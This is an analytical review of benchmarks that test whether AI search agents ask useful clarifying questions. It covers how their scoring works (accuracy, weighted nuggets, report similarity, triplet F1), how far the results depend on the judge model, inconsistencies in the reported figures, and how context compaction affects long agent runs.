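Deng and colleagues claim that asking ability barely changed in 15 months, and this fits some of their results better than others. Accuracy nearly doubled across OpenAI's models, from 7.6 percent for GPT-4o to 10.8 for GPT-4.1 and 13.7 for GPT-5. Anthropic's models fit the claim better, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 both scored 8.1 percent. Accuracy is also an indirect measure of asking. GPT-5 asked less than the older GPT-4o-mini, but its questions were more useful.

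Evidence on models newer than GPT-5 is mixed. Wang and colleagues' test on financial filings included such models, and most of the models tested gained nothing from being able to ask. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was clearly able to ask in DiscoBench. It asked at about 60 percent of the shared ambiguous checkpoints, and its detection F1 reached 75.6 with a simple reminder.

These tests use different tasks and prompts from InteractComp, so their results can't extend its trend line. They suggest that failing to ask remained common in 2026, but that it varies too much between models and prompts for "stagnation" to describe the field. Running newer models on InteractComp's original 210 questions would give a direct comparison.

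### Questions the user cannot answer

Clarify-Then-Search requires the model to ask a fixed number of questions (one, two or three), so it tests which questions the model chooses, but not whether it notices that it needs to ask or when it stops. When models had to ask one question, the simulated user replied "unknown" 60 percent of the time to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lowest rate of any model, and 70 percent of the time to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest.

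Huang and colleagues blame frequent questions about location. Almost half of Gemini's questions concerned a region, and the user had no answer to 87 percent of those that asked only about region. That rate was at least 75 percent for every model. Models may ask such questions because they sound sensible, but many of the hidden queries never mention a place.

The habit of asking about regions explains only some of the unanswered questions. Without the region-only questions, about 56 percent of Gemini's questions still went unanswered. Kimi-K2 seldom asked about regions, yet its overall unknown rate was 67 percent, higher than that of DeepSeek-V3.2, which asked about them constantly. Whatever the topic of the question, it is hard to guess which constraint was deleted from a one-line query.

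An agent that asks more questions is more likely to get at least one answered. For GPT-5.2, the chance of learning nothing fell from 62 percent with one question to 38 percent with two and 19 percent with three.

### What a question is worth

Huang and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask only when it expects to gain something. Their data allow a rough calculation. Let *p* be the chance that the user can answer, *g* the average improvement in the result when they do, and *c* the cost of the question to the user, measured in the same points. Then

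value of asking = *p* × *g* − *c*

Points here are percentage points of the weighted nuggets recovered. If an unanswered question leaves the result unchanged, *g* is the average gain divided by the share of questions answered. That assumption is reasonable because the model that rewrites the query must not fill in anything the user didn't say.

| Model | Questions answered (*p*) | Average gain (*p* × *g*) | Gain per answer (*g*) |
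|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 7.0 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 6.5 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 6.4 | 22 |
| ERNIE-4.5-Turbo | 32% | 4.0 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38% | 3.8 | 10 |
| Kimi-K2 | 33% | 3.3 | 10 |
| Qwen3-235B | 38% | 3.1 | 8 |

Gemini got the fewest answers but still came third because each answer improved its search so much. GPT-5.2 and Qwen got answers equally often, but the answers GPT-5.2 got improved its search more than twice as much. The unknown rate therefore doesn't measure how much a question helps, since a question can be easy to answer and barely change what the agent should look for.

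With GPT-5.2, asking one question is worthwhile if the trouble to the user is worth less than 7 points. When Gemini asks only about region, *p* is 13 percent. If an answer about region is worth as much as any other, the expected gain from that question is about 3 points, compared with 9 or 10 for Gemini's other questions.

Later questions may add much less. With three questions, GPT-5.2 got about 1.25 answers per query but gained only 6.9 points in total, slightly less than with one question. ERNIE's total gain rose from 4.0 to 6.9 and then 8.9 points, so its answers kept most of their value. GPT-5.2's one-question gain has a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.6 to 8.6 points, so its lack of further gain could be partly noise. But the prompt asks models to put their most informative question first, and if a model does this well, its later questions should add less.

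The size of *g* also depends on which model judges the results. All of these figures use ERNIE as the judge. The gain from one GPT-5.2 question is 7.0 points with ERNIE, but only 2.1 with GPT and 2.4 with Claude. Asking still helps under all three judges, but the break-even cost is about two thirds lower with GPT or Claude.

Finally, Huang and colleagues picked queries for which they expected clarification to help. If only a quarter of ordinary requests were like this and questions about the rest added nothing, an agent that always asks one question would gain 7.0 / 4, or about 1.8 points per request, and impose *c* on every user. An agent that asks only when something is missing would gain the same 1.8 points but impose *c* on only a quarter of users. The difference, three quarters of *c* per request, is the value of noticing whether something is missing, which a benchmark made up entirely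 of vague queries cannot measure.

### Answering too early and asking too long

*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) measures both whether a model stops asking too early and whether it stops too late. Its benchmark, AskBench, takes ordinary exam-style questions in mathematics, medicine, science and reasoning, removes important details, and lists what is missing. A medical question might lose a child's exact age, vital signs and diet. The tasks involve no web search, and the model must answer by its third turn. Besides accuracy, AskBench records coverage, the share of answers that the model gave only after it had obtained every missing detail, and redundant questioning, the share of tasks in which the model kept asking after it had everything.

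On 400 such tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a coverage of 12.4 percent and GPT-4.1 had 11.8 percent. Neither asked a redundant question, but they hardly asked any questions at all. Coverage is a harsh measure, though. Gemini still answered 56.7 percent of the tasks correctly, so in many cases it evidently didn't need all of the missing details, just as a doctor might reach the right diagnosis without knowing the child's exact age.

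Zhao and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to ask more questions. During training, the model lost 2 points for answering at an intermediate turn and 0.8 for a question that addressed none of the missing details, and it earned up to 1 point for a question that covered them all. Coverage rose from 21.4 to 67.9 percent and accuracy from 33.2 to 61.5 percent, while redundant questioning rose only from 0.3 to 3.0 percent. But a second version, trained to correct false claims in the user's question, asked redundant questions 46.3 percent of the time on tasks with false claims.

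Training also changed how the models handled clear requests. On a sample of tasks from IN3, the untrained model answered every clear request directly, while the first trained version did so for 62.5 percent of them and the second for 50 percent. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only eight clear requests, so they are very weak evidence. Still, a drop would be expected from a model whose training examples all had something wrong with them.

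A stricter version of AskBench, which requires the model to clarify in its first turn and answer in its second, is harder to interpret. On 400 questions with false claims, Gemini answered in the first turn 387 times and scored 1 percent. In the standard version, it scored 84 percent, and in about 75 percent of cases it had corrected all the false claims before answering. Correcting a mistake and answering in the same message serves the user well, so the 1 percent mostly measures whether Gemini followed an artificial rule.

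*VibeSearchBench* uses the user's replies to detect bad timing. It counts "redirects", user messages that suggest the agent moved on before finishing what the user wanted. These made up 3.4 to 6.3 percent of messages for every model, or somewhat less than one per conversation. Dismissals, where the user brushes a question aside, never exceeded 1.8 percent on professional tasks and were most common with Gemini 3.1 Pro on everyday ones.

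The paper attributes Gemini's dismissals to passivity and those of Claude Opus 4.6, which has the highest dismissal rate on professional tasks, to too much initiative. The evidence for both explanations is weak. The paper measures initiative by the number of steps an agent takes per user message, but most of those steps are searches, so the measure doesn't show how many questions the agent asked. Claude's dismissal rate of 1.8 percent is also barely above Kimi K2.6's 1.6 percent. These rates are shares of all user messages, so they can't be compared with Clarify-Then-Search's unknown rate, which is a share of replies to questions.

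Longer conversations also scored lower. On professional tasks, runs with more than 15 user messages had an average triplet F1 of about 0.18, compared with 0.23 for those with 10 or fewer. This doesn't show that the agents should have stopped sooner, because harder tasks take longer and the user in this benchmark reveals new needs only if the conversation continues.

### The cost to the user

None of these scores includes *c*, the burden a question places on the user. In InteractComp, a question uses up one of the agent's rounds but takes no effort from the simulated user. In DiscoBench, a needless question lowers detection F1 but doesn't affect final accuracy. A real person has to read the question, think about it and type a reply, and may have left the room while the agent was searching.

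In Zamani and colleagues' data from Bing's logs, searchers clicked on only about 17 percent of the clarification panes they were shown. The other searchers may have found the options useless, or they may have found what they wanted in the results below. A searcher can ignore a pane and keep reading the results, whereas an agent that waits for a reply does nothing until it gets one. People might accept a question much more readily before a half-hour research task than before a quick look-up, so *c* is unlikely to be a single number. To estimate it, researchers could randomly assign people to agents that ask zero, one or three questions, and record how long each person takes, how many give up and how satisfied the rest are with the result.

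A cheaper improvement needs no human participants. Every task in InteractComp and Clarify-Then-Search is underspecified, so agents aren't penalized for asking about everything. Both teams already have the missing information, so they could mix in complete versions of the tasks and deduct points for needless questions. The scores would then reward agents that can tell when they need to ask. This matters most for training. Deng and colleagues recommend InteractComp as a source of rewards for reinforcement learning, but training only on underspecified tasks gives a model no incentive to learn when not to ask.

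## Scoring the final result against a hidden goal

A question is only worth the user's trouble if it leads to a better result. The benchmarks measure that result with four main yardsticks.

| Yardstick | Benchmark | Reference | Credit for a partly correct output | Effect of adding true facts that the reference lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | InteractComp, DiscoBench | One name, number or date | None | None |
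| Weighted nugget recall | Clarify-Then-Search | Statements drawn from one search run | Yes | None |
| Similarity to a report | IDRBench | One finished report | Yes | Usually lowers the score |
| Triplet F1 | *VibeSearchBench* | A graph of about 300 facts | Yes | Lowers the score |

### A single right answer

In InteractComp, a correct answer is one or two words long, such as "Hornussen", and the score is simply

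accuracy = correct answers / all questions

Researchers can grade such answers with little judgement, even when they come from commercial products whose inner workings are hidden. Deng and colleagues found that OpenAI Deep Research answered 6.67 percent of the questions correctly and Doubao Deep Search 10.0 percent, about the same as the models in their own setup.

The score is also coarse. An agent that narrows the sport down to two candidates and picks the wrong one gets the same zero as an agent that never asked anything. The models get only about a tenth of the 210 questions right, so chance alone gives each score a standard error of about 2 percentage points, larger than many of the gaps between models. Deng and colleagues ranked the models in three separate runs and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The values were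 between 0.43 and 0.60, which means that, ignoring ties, two runs ordered 20 to 29 percent of model pairs differently. The researchers sensibly advise looking at broad bands of performance, not exact ranks.

For DiscoBench, Tao and colleagues also report a checkpoint pass rate, the share of steps in the chain that the agent gets right. With the neutral prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 57.0 percent of checkpoints but gave the right final answer to only 39.8 percent of questions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed slightly more checkpoints (57.6 percent) but answered fewer questions correctly (35.5 percent), so the two measures can rank models differently.

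GPT-5.4's reported accuracy of 27.5 percent needs a correction. A usage-policy filter blocked 37 of its questions, and Tao and colleagues seem to have counted these as wrong, since 27.5 percent is 58 out of 211. On the 174 questions it could attempt, its accuracy would be 33 percent.

### Weighted nuggets and the choice of judge

A person who asks for the best European universities for a master's in AI needs more than one word in reply. In Clarify-Then-Search, Huang and colleagues break a good reply into nuggets and give each a weight of 3 (essential), 2 (important) or 1 (supplementary). A language model acts as judge and decides whether the agent's answer covers each nugget fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0). Then

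score = 100 × sum of (weight × coverage) / sum of weights

If a reference has three nuggets with weights 3, 2 and 1, an answer that fully covers the first, partly covers the second and misses the third scores 100 × (3 + 1 + 0) / 6, or about 67. The score does not penalize extra statements, so in most benchmarks an agent could raise it by writing longer answers. That risk is smaller here because the same search agent, WebDancer, writes every answer.

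One question from GPT-5.2 raised WebDancer's score from 19.43 to 26.47, the best result for a single question.

| Model asking the questions | One question | Two questions | Three questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 26.5 | 27.1 | 26.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.9 | 26.2 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.9 | 26.9 | 27.1 |
| ERNIE-4.5-Turbo | 23.5 | 26.4 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.2 | 26.6 | 26.5 |
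| Kimi-K2 | 22.7 | 25.6 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 22.5 | 26.0 | 26.2 |

The gap between the best and worst models is 4 points with one question but only 1.5 points with two, so a second question largely makes up for a poor first one. The averages don't show that one question evidently helped a minority of queries a lot and the typical query little. With one question from ERNIE, the median score was 20.0, slightly below the 20.5 without any question, while the 90th percentile rose from 35 to 50. This uneven benefit is to be expected when the user so often answers "unknown".

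ERNIE judged all of these answers, but the gain from GPT-5.2's question is much smaller when GPT or Claude is the judge.

| Judge | No question | One question from ERNIE | One question from GPT-5.2 | Gain from GPT-5.2's question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE | 19.43 | 23.46 | 26.47 | 7.04 |
| GPT | 27.74 | 29.54 | 29.79 | 2.05 |
| Claude | 32.19 | 33.80 | 34.62 | 2.43 |

The order stays the same under all three judges, but GPT-5.2's lead over ERNIE falls from 3.0 points to 0.25 when GPT is the judge. Huang and colleagues give confidence intervals only for ERNIE's judgements, where the interval around the 7-point gain is about 3 points wide. If the other judges' intervals are similar, the 0.25-point lead is a tie and a 2-point gain is barely distinguishable from zero. Huang and colleagues also don't report how the other five models would rank under a different judge.

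GPT and Claude gave higher scores than ERNIE, especially to answers produced without clarification. Claude's scores were about 13 points higher than ERNIE's for those answers, but only 8 points higher for the answers that followed GPT-5.2's question. The "partly covered" label may explain this. It applies when an answer contains the main statement but lacks an important qualifier, which is probably common when the query is vague. If ERNIE gives such answers no credit where Claude gives half, their scores differ because of the details that a clarifying question is meant to supply. Counting how often each judge used each label would test this explanation.

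A smaller problem is that the baseline gives WebDancer the vague query unchanged, while the runs with clarification give it a version that ERNIE has rewritten to be clearer and better suited to search. The rewriting could help even when the user has revealed nothing. Huang and colleagues could have checked this by also testing vague queries that were rewritten without asking the user any questions.

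It is also hard to say whether 26 out of 100 is a poor score. The reference comes from a single WebDancer run on the full query, and Huang and colleagues don't report a second. A second run would probably find different pages and miss some of the nuggets, even with every constraint in the query. If it scored 40, GPT-5.2's single question achieved about a third of the gain possible with full information, but if it scored 80, the question achieved only about an eighth. Running it would have added less than 5 percent to the team's searches.

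Even the original run might not score 100, because a language model extracted the nuggets from the pages WebDancer retrieved, and the nuggets can include facts that WebDancer left out of its answer. If WebDancer found no evidence for some part of the request, that part has no nuggets, and a later answer gets no credit for covering it.

### Similarity to one finished report

Requests for long reports have no natural list of required facts. Feng and colleagues therefore score agents in IDRBench by comparing the agent's report with a finished report supplied with the task, averaging five measures of how well the two match.

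The first measure covers the whole text. An embedding model turns each report into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, then

similarity = (1 + cos) / 2

Two unrelated texts with a cosine of 0 therefore still get 0.5, or 50 on the benchmark's scale.

Three more measures apply the same idea to sentences, paragraphs and chunks of 300 tokens. Two passages match if their similarity is at least 0.8. Recall is the share of passages in the target report that match one in the agent's report, precision is the share of passages in the agent's report that match one in the target, and F1 combines the two. By the formula above, a similarity of 0.8 means a cosine of only 0.6, so two passages can match without making the same claim.

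The last measure, aspect coverage, is the only one that refers to what the user asked for. A language model derives 8 to 20 aspects from the original, detailed request. GPT-4.1 then grades both reports from 0 to 5 on each aspect, and the agent's result is

aspect coverage = average of min(agent's grade / target's grade, 1)

An agent that scores 3 on an aspect where the target report scores 4 gets 0.75 for that aspect. An agent that scores 5 gets 1, so covering an aspect better than the target earns nothing extra.

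| Model | Average score without questions | Average score with questions | Aspect coverage without questions | Aspect coverage with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5 | 80.5 | 95.9 | 98.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.5 | 79.9 | 86.4 | 92.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.6 | 79.0 | 95.6 | 96.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.4 | 78.6 | 90.1 | 93.5 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 67.6 | 75.5 | 87.4 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.0 | 69.7 | 81.8 | 91.7 |
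| Llama-4-Maverick | 54.8 | 65.8 | 53.1 | 66.5 |

Interaction raised scores by an average of 6.39 points across all seven models (95 percent confidence interval, 5.1 to 7.8). But Claude and GPT-5.1 scored about 96 on aspect coverage before asking anything, so they evidently guessed from the shortened request nearly everything the full one asked for. GPT-5.1's questions added only 1.2 points to its aspect coverage but 5.8 points to its chunk-level F1. For the strongest models, then, the gain mostly reflects a closer match to one particular report, and much less the recovery of details cut from the request.

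Some of the gain may also come from extra work. Claude's cost per report rose from $0.99 to $2.22 when it could ask questions, which suggests that it did more research or writing as well as better-directed research. But Qwen gained 5.7 points while its cost fell slightly, so a gain doesn't require more spending.

Interaction lowered the score in 19.9 percent of cases, but many of these losses could be noise. Feng and colleagues take them as a sign that a chance to clarify does not guarantee a better report, which may be right. Two of their side experiments appear to run the same models on the same 30 tasks with the same settings, so one can serve as a repeat of the other. GPT-5.1 averaged 76.96 in one and 75.98 in the other, and Grok-4.1-Fast averaged 72.89 and 74.68. If a repeat shifts the average of 30 tasks by 1 to 1.8 points, it typically shifts the score of a single task by √30 times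 as much, or roughly 5 to 10 points. With that much noise, even if interaction helped every task by the same 6.39 points, between 10 and 24 percent of tasks would still seem to get worse. The observed 19.9 percent lies well within that range, though the estimate rests on only two pairs of runs.

### How triplet F1 works

In *VibeSearchBench*, the agent has one more job after the conversation ends. It receives an instruction to turn everything relevant that it found into a list of triples. A language model then goes through the reference graph and decides, for each triple, whether the agent's list contains that information. The wording need not match, and several of the agent's triples can jointly cover one reference triple. The scores are

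recall = reference triples covered / all reference triples

precision = agent's triples that help to cover a reference triple / all of the agent's triples

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For a small example, take five triples from the reference graph on the history of calculus:

| Head | Relation | Tail | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Newton | work | Method of Fluxions | Yes |
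| Isaac Newton | notation system | Fluxion Notation | Yes |
| Method of Fluxions | publication year | 1671 | No |
| Newton and the Fluxion System | representative figure | Isaac Newton | No |
| Birth of Calculus and the Priority Dispute | subtopic | Newton and the Fluxion System | No |

Suppose the agent's list has four triples:

| Head | Relation | Tail | Helps to cover a reference triple? |
|---|---|---|---|
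| Newton | wrote | Method of Fluxions | Yes |
| Newton | used | Fluxion notation | Yes |
| Method of Fluxions | first published | 1736 | No |
| Method of Fluxions | translated by | John Colson | No |

Recall is 2/5, or 40 percent, and precision is 2/4, or 50 percent. F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.9, or 44 percent.

All four of the agent's facts are true. Newton finished the book in 1671, but it did not appear in print until 1736, in Colson's translation, so the error is in the reference. Dropping the two facts about the 1736 edition would raise the agent's precision to 100 percent and its F1 to 57 percent, but a user writing a blog series on this history would lose useful information. If the agent kept them and added the two missing triples about headings, its F1 would rise to 73 percent, although the user would learn almost nothing from those triples.

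Precision therefore measures agreement with the reference, not truth. Some of the agents' unmatched triples were surely padding. On the professional tasks, for example, 119 of the 120 triples in which Claude Opus 4.6 gave a volume or page number matched nothing in the reference. But the paper also counts some facts as failures that it describes as potentially accurate but not requested. The score doesn't distinguish a falsehood from a true but useless fact, or from a useful fact that the expert didn't think of.

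The reference graphs also include facts the user didn't ask for. The game buyer's graph includes the facts that Nvidia designed the GTX 1060 graphics card and that AMD designed the RX 580. The buyer asks which graphics card each game needs, but never who designed the cards. The agent's instructions tell it to extract only what the user asked for, so an agent that follows them will miss these triples.

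The graph also keeps results that the user later rejected, and the instructions call for these too. For example, it lists *DOOM: The Dark Ages* as a Gold-tier game even though the game runs on its studio's own engine, which the buyer doesn't accept. Triplet F1 thus measures how well the agent documented the whole search. An agent could recommend the right games and still score badly because it recorded few of the 229 facts, while one that recorded most of them could score well even if its final recommendation was wrong.

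Experts reviewed 50 runs to check the language-model judges. Three judges (Qwen3.5-397B, Kimi K2.6 and Seed2.0 Pro) each agreed with the experts more than 98.5 percent of the time. This is strong evidence for the recall scores, but the check covered only whether reference triples were present in the agent's list. Precision depends on whether the judge names all of the agent's triples that support a match. If two triples support the same reference fact and the judge names only one, the other counts as invalid. High agreement on recall also doesn't show that the reference is correct, as the date of Newton's book illustrates.

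### The main results of VibeSearchBench

The best result, an average F1 of 30.30, came from Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, a software framework that many people use as a personal assistant.

| Model | Precision in OpenClaw | Recall in OpenClaw | F1 in OpenClaw | F1 with ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.88 | 37.02 | 30.30 | 27.87 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25.41 | 33.28 | 27.64 | 27.04 |
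| Kimi K2.6 | 28.20 | 26.56 | 26.17 | 26.09 |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 28.48 | 24.83 | 25.23 | 23.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.43 | 20.22 | 23.62 | 23.54 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 23.00 | 25.38 | 23.10 | 22.84 |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.37 | 24.32 | 21.92 | 20.04 |

The F1 column averages the F1 scores of individual tasks, so it differs slightly from the F1 you would calculate from the other two columns. For example, Claude's average precision and recall would give an F1 of 31.1.

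Claude covered 37 percent of the reference facts, but nearly three quarters of its triples matched none of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest precision and the lowest recall, mainly because it rarely opened a page and relied on the short extracts in the search results. F1 weights precision and recall equally, which may not suit every user. Claude's output might be better for compiling a thorough history, and Gemini's for getting a short list with little to discard.

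Claude's lead with ReAct is doubtful because two parts of the paper are inconsistent. In the main results, Claude's average F1 on the professional tasks is 29.79. In the error analysis, which groups the same kind of runs by number of user messages, Claude's averages for the three groups are 20.3, 19.3 and 14.8. An overall average can't be higher than every group's average. Claude's precision on these tasks also differs, at 28.15 in the main results and 13.7 in the error analysis. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Seed2.0 Pro show similar but smaller discrepancies, while the figures for the other four models are consistent. The paper doesn't explain the difference. On the lower figures, Claude would be close to GPT-5.4, which came last. The error analysis covers only ReAct, so it can't confirm or refute Claude's 30.30 in OpenClaw.

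*VibeSearchBench* also reports that models find facts but fail to organise them. Coverage was 100 percent for relations such as "participating country" and "restructuring year", but 0 percent for relations such as "includes phase" and "representative benchmark". In one case, the reference linked the evolution of industrial policy to a heading called "Theoretical Foundations of Industrial Policy". The models instead wrote that industrial policy has market failure as a theoretical foundation, which would probably teach most readers more.

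The evidence for this pattern is weaker than it appears. The paper attributes the pattern to the best model, but the figures come from Kimi K2.6, on the professional tasks only. They cover eight relations, chosen to represent the two extremes. These relations occur 225 times, and every count is a multiple of three, which suggests that the same triples appear once for each of three runs. If so, the pattern is based on about 75 distinct triples out of roughly 37,000 in the professional graphs.

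Missing headings can't account for most of the low recall. The calculus graph has 5 themes and 23 subtopics, so about 28 of its 349 triples just link one heading to another. An agent that missed all of them could still reach 92 percent recall.

### Do users prefer the results that score higher?

*VibeSearchBench* starts from the complaint that agents score well on benchmarks while users remain dissatisfied, yet no user rated an agent's result in its experiments. Feng and colleagues came closer by having two people answer an agent's questions on ten tasks. But they still scored the reports by similarity to the target, and did not ask whether people liked them better. Their simulated user steers the agent towards the target report, so a higher score shows that the steering worked, but not that a person would be more satisfied.

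Some evidence on nuggets comes from real users. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) used data from Search Arena, a website where people type a query, see answers from two search systems and vote for the better one. For each of about 5,100 queries, GPT-4.1 listed nuggets from the retrieved pages and the two answers, then checked which nuggets each answer contained. Users chose a winner in 3,475 of these comparisons. The nugget scores matched the users' choice in 54 percent of them, favoured the other answer in 24 percent and tied in the rest.

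The researchers consider this a strong result for a measure that ignores style, layout and citations. When the nugget score favoured one answer, the user preferred the same answer 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The score is therefore useful for comparing systems over thousands of queries, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular user was satisfied.

Vague queries may be even harder to score. For 19 percent of ambiguous queries, the nugget score favoured the answer the user had rejected, compared with 15 percent of queries that mainly called for knowledge. With only 196 ambiguous queries, this difference could be due to chance, but one example shows how the score and the user can disagree. A user typed only "Potatoes". One answer covered history and nutrition, and the other covered varieties and cooking methods. The nugget score favoured the first,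 but the user preferred the second. The nuggets were based on the query and the available texts, neither of which showed that this user cared more about cooking.

Nuggets based on a hidden goal should avoid this mistake. In Clarify-Then-Search, for instance, the reference would come from a full query such as "ways to cook potatoes". Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues may therefore underestimate how well that benchmark's scores would match its users' preferences. But they analysed only single answers, so their results don't show whether users find a better final answer worth the trouble of answering questions first.

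*Multimodal DeepResearcher* (2025) claims that comparing long reports with a reference typically fails to match people's standards, but it relies on earlier work for this and doesn't test it. *CompareDR* (2026) needs no reference report. Its evaluator checks each report separately and also compares two reports directly, weighing what each contributes. It agreed with people's preferences on 69 of 80 pairs (86 percent). In a second test, with 119 revised reports whose changes in quality people had confirmed, its macro-F1 (an F1 score averaged over the possible verdicts) was 64.2 percent, compared with 37.8 percent for scoring each report on its own.

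This suggests that IDRBench could directly compare an agent's reports with and without interaction, instead of measuring how far each is from a third report. The judge would still need to know the hidden goal, since two reports on the Diamond Sutra may be equally good in general while only one discusses marriage and parenting. The people in *CompareDR* judged reports on tasks set by the benchmark, so even 86 percent agreement with them may overstate agreement with someone who had asked for the report and had to use it.

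## What happens when the conversation no longer fits in the context window

In *VibeSearchBench*, the agent writes its list of triples after the conversation ends, using whatever is still in its context window. By the end of a long task, the window no longer holds much of what the agent read, and it may also be missing some of what the user asked for.

### How the window fills up

A language model has no memory of its own between steps, so the software that runs it sends the whole history again each time. In the game buyer's task, the history grows like this:

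1. The buyer's opening request takes up about 20 tokens.
2. The agent searches, and each search adds ten results by default, with a title, an address and a short extract for each.
3. The agent opens some of the pages, and the page reader adds a summary of what they contain.
4. The agent shows the buyer what it has found. The buyer adds a condition, and the agent goes back to searching.
5. After many such rounds, the next step would take the history past the limit of 256,000 tokens.

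With ReAct, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 116 web searches and 49 page visits per professional task. Across all tasks, it processed about 11.5 million tokens per run in 110 steps, so its history averaged roughly 100,000 tokens per step. GPT-5.4 searched more, averaging 236 searches per professional task and 325 per everyday task, and wrote nearly 180,000 tokens per run. Gemini 3.1 Pro made about 33 searches per run, rarely opened a page, and never filled the context window.

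The user's messages take up almost none of the context window. The game buyer's ten scripted lines total about 300 words, or less than 0.2 percent of it.

### What a summary keeps and what it drops

When a conversation reaches the context limit, compaction replaces the history with a summary. *RECAP* (2026), a paper on training agents to work with compaction, includes the instruction it uses. The model must write a concise handover note covering its progress and key decisions, important constraints, the remaining steps and any critical data. The software then deletes everything except the original task prompt, the note and the agent's latest step, and the agent continues from those.

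On a benchmark with complete questions, the original prompt contains the whole goal, so compaction can't remove it. But the game buyer asks only for "good new games" in the original prompt and gives every condition later, so any condition the summary omits is lost.

A summary could omit a condition that the agent has already applied. Suppose the agent has removed all games with in-app purchases when it has to write a summary. It might record the shortlist and note that the next step is to find each game's engine, but leave out the condition about purchases because it seems finished. If the agent later comes across a game it had missed, its context will contain no instruction to check for in-app purchases. The next compaction will summarise the first summary, so it can't restore the condition.

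*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes a case like this. A user asked an agent to reply to a friend with film titles "as per their request". The summary shortened this to sending the list of films, and the agent sent every title it had found, including some the friend had not asked for. The paper also surveyed 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that most call for decisions and next steps, which encourages this kind of shortening.

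Compaction can also lower the score without making the agent less useful. The final instruction in *VibeSearchBench* requires facts from every turn, including results that the user later rejected, and forbids tool use. Suppose the agent tells the buyer the price of *DOOM: The Dark Ages*, and the buyer later rules the game out because of its engine. If a summary then omits the price, the agent can't look it up again and loses credit for that triple, although the buyer had the price while considering the game. A grader could avoid this by also collecting facts from the agent's messages to the user. Comparing the scores with and without those messages would show how much of the loss comes from facts that the agent gave the user but left out of its final answer.

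### Runs with and without compaction

*VibeSearchBench* compares the triplet F1 (here out of 100) of ReAct runs that triggered compaction with those that didn't.

| Model | Runs with compaction | F1 with compaction | F1 without | Gap | Share of runs × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.0% | 17.5 | 25.9 | 8.4 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.0% | 18.3 | 27.5 | 9.2 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 16.0% | 13.5 | 24.7 | 11.2 | 1.8 |
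| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 16.0% | 15.0 | 25.6 | 10.6 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 6.8% | 15.1 | 27.3 | 12.2 | 0.8 |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 0.8% | not reported | 20.5 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | – | 23.1 | – | – |

For GPT-5.4 on professional tasks, the paper also counts how often each run compacted its context. Average F1 was 24.8 in the 22 runs without compaction, 18.5 in the 52 runs with one compaction, and 11.7 in the 24 runs with two or more. The paper concludes that compaction destroys what the agent has found and forces it to search again, which refills the window.

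That may well happen, but these figures don't show it. A run triggers compaction because it is long, and it may be long because the task is hard. An agent looking for an obscure fact in scattered sources will search more and be less likely to find it, whatever the size of its window. The three GPT-5.4 groups contain 98 runs in total, about one for each of the 100 professional tasks, so the groups probably share almost no tasks.

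Long runs can score worse even when a model rarely compacts its context. Seed2.0 Pro almost never did, yet on professional tasks its F1 was 22.9 in runs with at most 10 user messages and 16.7 in runs with more than 15. Some of that difference could come from malformed output, which gave 28 of Seed's runs a score of zero. Gemini, which never compacted, lost less than 1 point in its longest conversations, so the effect of length varies between models.

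The team ran every task three times with each model, so it could compare compacted and uncompacted runs of the same task. This would remove most of the effect of task difficulty, but a run that goes badly from the start will probably also last longer, which makes compaction more likely.

### How much of the low score could compaction explain?

If compaction caused the whole gap, preventing it would raise a model's average by the gap multiplied by the share of runs with compaction. For GPT-5.4 that is 8.4 × 0.72, or about 6 points. For Kimi K2.6 it is 0.8 points, because few of its runs overflow the context window. These are probably upper limits, since harder tasks must account for some of the gap.

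An extra 6 points would move GPT-5.4 from last place to fourth, almost level with Kimi K2.6. But no model averaged more than 27.5 even in its uncompacted runs, so overflow can't be the main reason scores on this benchmark are so low.

The estimate for Claude is unreliable because the compaction table conflicts with the main results for three models, as the error analysis discussed earlier did for the same three. Claude's compacted and uncompacted runs together average 21.8, but the main table has 27.9. The corresponding figures are 23.9 and 27.0 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and about 20.5 and 23.2 for Seed2.0 Pro. For all three models, the main table's average is higher than even the average for uncompacted runs, which is impossible if both tables describe the same runs. The two tables agree to within half a point for the other four models, including GPT-5.4.

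The 256,000-token limit is also a design choice of the benchmark. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both accept about a million tokens, and most of their runs needed no more than one compaction at 256,000. Rerunning both models with their full windows would be a simple way to measure how much the limit lowers their scores.

### Giving the agent helpers or a notebook

*VibeSearchBench* also tested ways to reduce how much the main agent in OpenClaw had to keep in its context window. One let the agent hand parts of the search to sub-agents, each with its own window. Another, which the paper calls local memory, let it save notes outside the window during a task.

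| Model | Setting | Compactions per professional run | F1, professional | F1, everyday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | Standard | 0.11 | 27.4 | 24.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Sub-agents | 0.13 | 26.5 | 23.5 |
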